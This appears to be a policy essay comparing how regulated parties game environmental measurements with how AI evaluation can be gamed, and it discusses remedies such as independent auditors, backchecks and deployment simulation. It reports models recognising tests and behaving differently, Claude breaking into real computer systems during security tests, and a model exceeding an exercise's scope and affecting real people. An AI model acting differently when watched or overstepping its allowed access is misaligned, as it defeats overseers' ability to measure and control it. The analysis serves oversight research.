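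An AI developer can get a similar benefit without changing any number, by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only their preferred version's score. The policy was not public, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most from it.

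The leaderboard turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten versions and keeping the best added about 100 points to the highest score.

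Part of such a gain can be real, because a company that builds ten different models and releases the best one gives its users a better model. The rest is luck, since any score based on a limited number of votes is partly random. If ten identical models have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points above the average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested this on the real leaderboard and found that submitting several versions could raise the best score even when the underlying models were identical.

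The statistical test that exposed the Chinese cities is unlikely to work on AI companies. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* could draw on up to 135,000 daily readings, while a frontier developer releases a few major models a year. If one model's result falls just below a regulatory threshold, a regulator would need to see the developer's other test runs to tell whether that is a coincidence.

### Waste gas made to be destroyed

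Carbon credits reward a project for reducing emissions, so somebody has to estimate a baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. Raising the baseline can be easier than reducing emissions. The best-documented case involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when making another chemical, HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell those credits to buyers who needed to meet emissions targets.

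In Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Lambert Schneider, an independent carbon-market specialist, says that factories earned thousands of credits for each tonne of waste gas they destroyed. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that the credits could be worth more than the cost of making a factory's main product.

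Suppose a factory produces 150 tonnes of waste gas a year and earns 10,000 credits for each tonne it destroys. If it destroys all the gas, it earns 1.5 million credits. If it runs the process less carefully, produces 300 tonnes and destroys it all, it earns 3 million. The factory releases no gas in either case, but the buyers of the extra credits can emit another 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

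In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined Russian factories that destroyed the strong greenhouse gases HFC-23 or SF6. All the projects raised their waste gas production to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying the extra gas. Physics Today reported that at least two plants did not increase output of their main product to match. Anja Kollmuss told The Daily Star (*Carbon credits like 'printing money'*) that the researchers could not prove fraud, only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, disputed their account.

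*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study, found the same pattern in another part of the Kyoto system, which makes coincidence less likely. The factories it studied in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

In AI, the baseline is usually another model or method, and the choice of baseline can change how good a result looks. For example, OpenAI developed a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave, and compared it with two alternatives for types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method was more accurate in all four comparisons with tests based on difficult prompts, and in eight of eleven comparisons with the simple assumption that the new model would behave like the previous one. OpenAI published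 both results, but a company could make its method look better by publishing only the first.

A developer who picks a weak rival for comparison misleads readers but doesn't make any model more dangerous, whereas the factories did produce more gas. A closer parallel would be a regulator that rewarded developers for how much their safeguards reduced a risk. One developer might cut its rate of harmful answers from 50% to 5%, a 90% reduction, while another cut its rate from 4% to 2%, a 50% reduction. The first developer would have the larger reduction but the more dangerous product. A limit on the final rate would avoid this problem.

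### When nobody wrote the cheat

People designed Volkswagen's software to behave differently during tests. American law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it. The laboratory test was easy to describe in code, and investigators could ask who had written that code and why.

A model can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it to. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a kind of reasoning about the model's own situation that grew during training meant to improve capabilities. A ban on installing a defeat device would not clearly cover this, because nobody installed one. An inspector also could not find the behaviour by reading a few lines of code, because it comes from the numbers the model learned in training.

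Penalties that require intent therefore cover fewer cases in AI. They could still apply to a developer that deliberately trains a model to look good in tests, or that discovers a large gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use and hides it. Hiding a gap may be easier to prove than deliberate training, since it requires evidence of what the developer knew rather than how the behaviour arose.

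The environmental cases also show how rarely outsiders can prove intent. Zou used satellite data to infer a response to the monitoring schedule, and Kollmuss could not prove fraud even after finding a sudden rise in waste gas. Both had good evidence of a gap between the measured and the real result, which is enough for a regulator if the law requires measured parties to limit that gap, whatever its cause. An AI developer under such a law would have to measure how differently its model behaves in tests and in use, and act if the difference is too large. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track this gap for its agents.

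The gap between cars' fuel use in the laboratory and on the road is a better precedent for AI than the Volkswagen scandal. The gap grew for years while most carmakers followed the rules, and regulators responded by changing the measurement.

### More realistic tests

Europe replaced its laboratory emissions test in 2017 with one closer to normal driving. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reports that the new procedure cut the gap between official and real emissions from 33% to 8% in 2018. By 2022, official emissions had fallen by 7.3% but emissions on the road by only 2.3%, which implies that the gap had grown again to about 14%.

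The official calculation also had some errors built into it. A plug-in hybrid runs on either a battery or fuel, so its rating depends on an assumption about how far people drive on each. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* covers an analysis by the campaign group Transport and Environment of data from 220,000 cars. The average official figure fell 14% between cars registered in 2023 and those registered in 2024, from 28 to 24 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, while real emissions rose 5%, from 138 to 145 grams.

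AI testers can make tests more realistic too. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the tools and data in a test need to respond realistically, because inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model. Testers can also build tests from real failures. In July 2026, OpenAI described how, after several incidents, it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. So improving a model with a test in mind isn't always gaming. It helped here because the tests resembled the work closely enough.

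A realistic AI test will probably lose its value faster than Europe's car test did. Carmakers redesign their engines over years, while evaluation awareness rose sharply in Chinese models within months.

### Measuring ordinary use

The more durable remedy for cars was to measure them on the road. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that, after the Volkswagen scandal, the American regulator told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices to its laboratory tests. In Europe, new cars have had to carry a device since 2021 that records how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel, according to the European Environment Agency. The law requires the European Commission to check whether official figures still represent real driving. The Commission says national authorities must also test cars already in use.

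Data from these devices show how much a small sample of test drives can miss. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used data from about 8 million cars. For 2023, it estimated a gap of about 20% for petrol and diesel cars and about 400% for plug-in hybrids, according to EVMagz. Finding the gap does not close it, and carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction to the plug-in hybrid calculation planned for 2027, according to The Next Web.

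For AI, the equivalent is to observe a model in ordinary use, or to imitate that use before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a way to imitate it. The company takes earlier conversations with real users, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Because the conversations are real, they contain fewer signs of a test. The new model's rate of evaluation awareness was close to the rate in actual use.

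OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Tests based on difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method was hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because the simulation has to imitate the files, networks and other systems that affect their behaviour. This limitation is serious because an agent can do more damage than a model that only writes replies.

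Fuel meters also raise fewer privacy concerns than the AI method, because a car's fuel use reveals little about its owner, while conversations with a chatbot can be very private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get these conversations, and it has studied whether public ones could substitute for them. A regulator could instead require the developer to run the simulation and report the results, but it would then have to trust the developer unless an independent auditor checked the work.

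### Surprise checks and fixed baselines

Zou's findings suggest that air monitoring days should not be announced in advance. If monitors ran on randomly chosen days, a factory could keep its reading low only by polluting less all the time. Monitoring every day would have the same effect but cost more. Mu and colleagues consider using satellites and estimates from other data to fill the gaps when a monitor is switched off. In China, automated monitors reduced officials' opportunity to alter readings.

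Surprise is harder to achieve with AI. A regulator can test a model unannounced, which would stop the developer from preparing a special version, but the model may still recognise the test from its content. The most promising way to prevent this is to draw test cases from ordinary use, so that an evaluator's request looks like any other user's.

Selective publication has a simpler remedy, which requires no progress in understanding how models think. A developer could register each official test before running it and report every result, including those for versions it never releases. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. A leaderboard's operators could apply the rule themselves by limiting the number of private versions and publishing all their scores.

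Waste gas credits show why the measured party shouldn't control the baseline. A scheme can cap the amount of waste gas eligible for credits at what a factory produced before it could earn any. Waste gas fell during periods without credits, which is good reason to expect such a cap to work, although it doesn't show how strict the cap should be. An old baseline can also be too generous if the factory would have become cleaner anyway.

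A regulator comparing AI models should likewise name the comparison model and the test conditions before the developer sees any results. Otherwise a tester can make a rival look weak by using it badly. When the aim is to limit harm, the regulator can often avoid this problem by judging the new model's own rate of harmful behaviour, which doesn't depend on the choice of comparison.

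## Who takes the measurement and who pays for it

Fixing the test conditions in advance does little good if the person taking the reading wants a particular result. Factories, city governments and AI developers often choose that person or take the reading themselves. A large experiment in India tested what happens when they can't.

### Auditors who worked for the factory

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sends the results to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for filing a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while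 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping readings and making up the numbers.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of another arrangement, run with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For two years, each treatment plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor's fee of 45,000 rupees came from a central pool and was the same whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors were paid more if their readings were close to these backchecks.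 The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants that were still audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants didn't know their readings could be checked. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of the plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had put 73% of plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

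The new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the treatment plants than at the control plants. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of firms.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest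 audits therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties.

The size of the effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had a record of violations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

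The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this change helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and a lenient auditor would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

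### A pass mark on the screen

Auditors may misreport even when someone else gets the reward. Cammelli, Six and Garrett (2026), in *False reporting undermines the integrity of supply chain sustainability initiatives*, studied a programme that encouraged cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire to plant shade trees. Nordqvist (2026), in *Cocoa study finds monitoring change cut estimated false reporting*, describes the experiment, which covered 407 farms. A farmer earned a reward if the auditor's count of planted trees came within 20% of the number of seedlings the farmer had reported. The auditor entered the count in a phone app, learned at once whether the farm had passed, and could then change the entry.

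On 203 farms, the auditor could see the farmer's count. Auditors changed 34% of the counts that had failed and 9% of those that had passed. The researchers treated the difference, about 25 percentage points, as an estimate of collusion or other false reporting. On the other 204 farms, the app hid the farmer's count, and the difference fell to 11 points. Auditors showed no such pattern when they counted wild trees, which had no effect on the reward.

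The 25% applies to counts that failed at first, so it amounts to about 36 of the 203 farms, and nobody has proved fraud in any of these cases. Honest auditors might also recount after seeing a fail, which could explain part of the 11 points that remained when the farmer's number was hidden. Honest recounts can't easily explain the drop from 25 to 11 points, because they should be about as common whether or not the number is hidden. Hiding the number required no extra farm visits. The app could also lock the first count before it shows whether the farm has passed.

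### Instruments that bypass the official

China dealt with false pollution reports by taking local officials out of the process. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that an automatic monitoring programme introduced in 2014 revealed how much city officials had been underreporting. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, that cities reported just before and just after they automated. Actual pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so a sudden rise in the reported level suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

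Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, the old ones had missed about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35 = 0.26). An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures probably left many of them less protected than they wanted to be.

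Satellites can measure conditions in a country without its cooperation. Columbia Climate School's *New Environmental Performance Index Highlights Sustainability Gains and the Challenges Ahead* (2026) reports that more than half of the 47 indicators in the 2026 EPI use AI-enabled tools, including analysis of satellite data. A new indicator tracks grasslands worldwide, a task researchers once thought nearly impossible, and its data show that half are already degraded.

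Satellites still depend on some information from the ground. A satellite image can show whether a cocoa farm has replaced forest, but Nordqvist points out that the image has to match the right plot. If the farmer or the buyer records the wrong location, the wrong plot gets checked, however good the image is.

Gray Swan and FAR.AI can test a publicly available AI model without the developer's help, which is a little like observing land by satellite. Outsiders cannot observe a model that only its developer's staff use, and that model may be the company's most capable.

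### Who measures frontier AI now

Most information about frontier models comes from their developers, who test them before release and decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

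Some developers invite outside evaluators. The best known is METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models too. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, relying partly on a survey that five of them answered. A survey requires the least access but gives the weakest evidence, because each company describes itself.

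Preparing data for outsiders can expose an error before they begin work. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner, where a wrong setting had connected the model to the internet.

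### What METR saw at Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three METR researchers saw only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

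The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore offers little reassurance about later models, because limited capability will provide less protection as models improve.

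Jurkovic and colleagues could look for gaps in the argument but could not check the underlying results, like a Gujarat official who reads an audit without ever taking a water sample.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their findings.

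The company can still redact the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help rivals speed up their work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that important evidence was missing. It had learned more from its greater access, but the public still could not check its reasoning.

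METR was willing to criticise a company that invited it in, which is evidence against crude falsification of the kind seen in Gujarat. When it updated its review of an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) also disclosed the changes by publishing both versions and an appendix on the differences. The more likely problem is that the company controls what an evaluator sees, so even an honest evaluator can be working from incomplete facts.

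### The Gujarat reforms, one by one

Before the reforms, Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, paid them and received their reports. Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluation share some of these features, so the question is which of the reforms could work for AI.

**Random assignment.** The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough for a meaningful draw. AI has only a few qualified evaluators, and their skills differ. SecureBio, for instance, has expertise in biological risks, which doesn't qualify it to judge a company's computer security. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. A public body could appoint a suitable evaluator for several years and reserve the right to dismiss it. This would stop the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, which random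 assignment was mainly meant to prevent. But long appointments are risky, because earlier research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors struggle to stay impartial when they are deeply involved with a client.

A common pool is the easiest part to copy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. A levy on developers could fill the pool, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access, which a developer could withdraw after a bad report. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI evaluators would need a legal right of access backed by a comparable penalty.

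**Backchecks.** A government institute could repeat some of the evaluator's tests. It wouldn't need a copy of the secret model weights, because it could run the tests on the developer's own computers, provided it could verify that the model was the same one. The small number of developers does change how much it would have to repeat. If a checker repeats a share r of results chosen at random, and an evaluator has falsified n of them, then

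chance of rechecking at least one false result = 1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, while an AI evaluator who falsifies three major results has only a 49% chance. Raising r to 50% increases the evaluator's chance to 88%, so a regulator with few results to check should repeat a larger share of them.

Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a second measurement to compare with the first. A bonus could work for measuring how often an attack gets through a safeguard, because a second tester can repeat the measurement. No instrument can provide a second measurement for a judgement such as METR's that catastrophic risk is low. The nearest substitute would be another evaluator's opinion, but paying evaluators to agree would penalise one who notices a danger that the other has missed.

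Measurements can be useful even when the results are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator. An AI evaluator could likewise give an agency the full results and publish only a summary. The agency would need staff who can understand and protect the evidence, and the public would have to trust them.

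The experiment would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. Gujarat had 473 plants to divide into two groups, but with only nine developers, differences between the companies would hide any effect. A regulator could instead randomly choose which tests to recheck within each company and see whether results become more accurate when evaluators know a recheck is possible.

### Evaluators inside the labs

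Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some of this. In September 2026 he committed the company to hosting evaluators, and his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about their release, talk directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. A Gujarat auditor, by comparison, spent about three days a year at each plant.

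David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks was attacking the whole plan, but the charge has some merit for this part. Hosting a team of evaluators could be a minor cost for a large developer and a heavy one for a small rival. Contributions based on revenue would ease that imbalance but wouldn't remove the concern that a leading company is helping to design its own inspection.

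*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so lack of money is probably not the main problem.

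Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one contract, which a small non-profit might not be. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damaging report on a popular model could hurt that business. Paying evaluators from a pool would not remove this second interest.

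### Testing the same model twice

AI test results are easier to check than pollution readings because a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them. A second tester can run the same version with the same prompts, tools and settings, as often as the budget allows. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a backcheck, so one mismatch proves little, and Duflo and colleagues had to compare averages over many readings.

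A model's failure rate should stay the same across repeated tests, even though individual answers vary by chance. Suppose a developer reports that its model fails 2% of the time, and a checker sees eight failures in 100 independent runs. If the reported rate were right, eight or more failures would occur in only about one in a thousand such checks. The checker would have good reason to ask what was different about the developer's test.

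Repetition also catches behaviour that a single test would probably miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise 43 times. In nine runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. A tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even after 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Ten times as many runs with the same proportion of failures would narrow that range to between 17% and 25%.

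The conditions in that evaluation could not be repeated exactly because the model had access to the live internet, which changes from day to day. A closed simulation is safer and easier to repeat exactly. Repeating an evaluation also requires the developer to keep the tested version of the model available.

Rerunning the same test can show whether an evaluator reported the results correctly, but it can't correct for evaluation awareness, so a checker also needs new tests based on ordinary use.

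## Tying a number to a required action

An accurate, independently checked measurement can still have no effect if nobody has to act on it. Many fisheries address this with a harvest control rule, a formula that sets the amount of fishing allowed based on the latest estimate of the fish stock. Managers agree on the formula before they know whose income it will cut.

### Cutting the catch before the stock collapses

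The starting point is a limit called B_lim, the weight of breeding fish below which a stock may struggle to replace itself. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the Northeast Atlantic, estimates this limit for each major stock. For haddock in the Celtic Sea and nearby waters, ICES (2025) puts it at 9,227 tonnes.

Scientists can only estimate the stock, so an estimate of 9,500 tonnes could easily hide a true figure of 9,000. ICES therefore adds a margin for error and calls the higher level B_pa, for "precautionary approach":

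B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the typical error of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. Magnusson explains in *Bpa*, the manual page for a program that does this calculation, that if the estimate is above B_pa, managers can be at least 95% sure the true stock is above B_lim. The formula uses 1.645 because 5% of values on a normal curve lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. With σ at 0.2, an error of roughly 20%, the margin is exp(0.329), or about 1.39, which puts B_pa for the haddock at 12,822 tonnes.

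For this stock, B_pa is also the trigger. Above it, ICES recommends a fishing rate (F) of 0.353, at which boats would take about 30% of the fish in a year if none died of other causes. According to Cardinale, a Swedish fisheries scientist, ICES caps target rates like this one so that the chance of the stock falling below B_lim is no more than 5%. Below the trigger, the rate falls in step with the stock:

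F = F_target × B / B_trigger

If the haddock stock shrank to three-quarters of the trigger level, F would drop to 0.265 and boats would take about 23% of the smaller stock. The catch would therefore be about 41% lower than at the trigger. If a stock falls below B_lim, ICES may advise against any fishing.

A gradual cut also makes cheating less worthwhile. A Chinese city could gain a "blue sky" day by lowering one reading from 101 to 100, but a fleet that gets the estimate of its fish stock raised by 1% is allowed to catch only slightly more.

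The 95% assurance depends on σ being accurate, and the 0.2 used for the haddock is a default value. If the real σ were 0.4, a stock estimated to be exactly at B_pa would have about a one in five chance of being below B_lim. Some fisheries have used wider margins. In 1999, the countries that fish Norwegian spring-spawning herring agreed on a B_lim of 2.5 million tonnes and a B_pa of 5 million, which is the margin the formula gives when σ is about 0.42.

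### Rules that governments can override

Ray Hilborn and other fisheries scientists reported in 2020 that regularly assessed fish stocks, which supply about half of the world's marine catch, were growing on average. Regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard and had about half the abundance. This is good evidence for fisheries management as a whole, but weaker evidence for harvest control rules in particular, because well-managed regions also tend to have better data and stricter policing.

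Cod in the Barents Sea show two ways a stock can decline despite a rule. The Institute of Marine Research (2025), which advises the Norwegian government, found the stock below B_pa, though still above B_lim, after a long period in which few young fish joined it. A catch limit can soften such a decline but can't produce more young fish. Governments had also set the 2025 quotas for cod and haddock above the scientific advice. The institute projected that both stocks would grow if managers followed the rules, and warned that further fishing above the advice would raise the risk of the cod falling below B_lim.

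Sometimes a rule can't repair the damage quickly even if everyone obeys it. For pollack around Britain and Ireland, ICES (2025) calculated that the stock could not return to its trigger level by 2027 even if nobody caught any in 2026. In the same advice, ICES allowed some fishing, although it had previously advised none. It attributes the increase to a new assessment method and new reference points, adopted after a scientific review. The new figures may well be better than the old ones, but the case shows that whoever sets the reference points can change the required action even if the number of fish stays the same.

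### Nine limits for one planet

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) identified nine processes that help keep the planet in the fairly stable condition of the past 10,000 years, including the climate, the ozone layer and the variety of species. They proposed numerical limits for seven of them.

Each planetary boundary sits at the cautious end of an uncertain range. For carbon dioxide, the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so the boundary was 350. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) later narrowed the range to 350–450 but kept the boundary at 350. A boundary in the middle of the range would have moved from 450 to 400. ICES calculates its margin from an estimated error and a stated 5% risk, whereas the distance between a planetary boundary and the danger is a matter of judgement. Rockström and colleagues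 acknowledge this and say the distance depends on how much risk societies are willing to take.

Staying within one planetary boundary doesn't make up for crossing another, because a healthy ozone layer does nothing to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. Crossing one can even make another more dangerous to cross. Richardson and colleagues point to growing evidence that damage to the climate can increase the risks from damage to living systems, and vice versa. The original boundaries were set on the assumption that no others had been crossed, so some may now be too generous.

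The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) found in September that the world had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate, living systems, nutrient flows, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Ozone and airborne particles remain within their global limits, although particle levels are over the limit in some regions, including South Asia.

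The number of planetary boundaries crossed has risen from three in 2009 to seven, but this rise exaggerates how much the planet has changed. Novel entities had no numerical limit in 2009. One of the current measures for living systems, the share of plant growth that people use or prevent, dates from 2023. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the world had already passed the limit for that measure by the late 19th century.

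### The dispute over the boundaries

In the best-known attack, the ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018, *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*) argued that no evidence supports a global tipping point for species loss, and that the limit of ten extinctions a year per million species is therefore arbitrary. They also saw a moral hazard, in which people treat any damage short of the limit as acceptable. They preferred targets that managers can act on, such as protecting 17% of the world's land.

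Rockström, Richardson and Steffen answered the article in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They said they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that even where a tipping point is likely, they don't place the boundary on it. They also pointed out that governments could equally relax after protecting 17% of the land.

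The reply is right about the tipping points, since the 2009 paper clearly separates them from boundaries. It is less convincing on arbitrariness. Without a tipping point, scientists can show that more extinctions are worse, but not that the line belongs at ten rather than twenty. Such a line can still be useful, just as speed limits are useful even though their exact values are arbitrary.

Other critics object to particular limits. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman call the repeatedly revised biodiversity boundaries misleading and harmful to practical conservation. Richardson and colleagues set the limit for novel entities at zero, and *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* objects that modern societies depend on synthetic substances and will keep making them. A limit of zero also doesn't show how severe the problem is or whether it is getting worse. A rule that an AI model must never give a harmful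 answer would have the same flaw, because every large model would break it and it wouldn't help the regulator tell which ones to worry about.

The more basic difference from fisheries is that no government has to act when the world crosses a planetary boundary. The boundaries are warnings about risk, which others have to turn into duties.

### Computing power as a legal line

Two AI laws tie duties to the amount of computing used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It may argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. California's frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and applies its heaviest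 duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Developers can estimate the number of operations with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one.

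Compute is easier to measure than the size of a fish stock, but it is a weak guide to danger. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and a harmless specialist model may use a lot of it. The duties in both laws suit such a rough proxy because a model over the threshold faces testing and disclosure rather than a ban, so wrongly including a harmless model mostly creates unnecessary paperwork.

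### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Company safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are meant to track the danger more directly. A typical threshold describes an ability, such as giving substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer promises stronger safeguards or tighter security if a model reaches the threshold.

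In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it graded had published such frameworks, but that the thresholds were rarely quantitative. Outsiders therefore can't tell what test result would cross one. It is also often unclear who would act. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and it is uncertain which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

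The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if rivals don't adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

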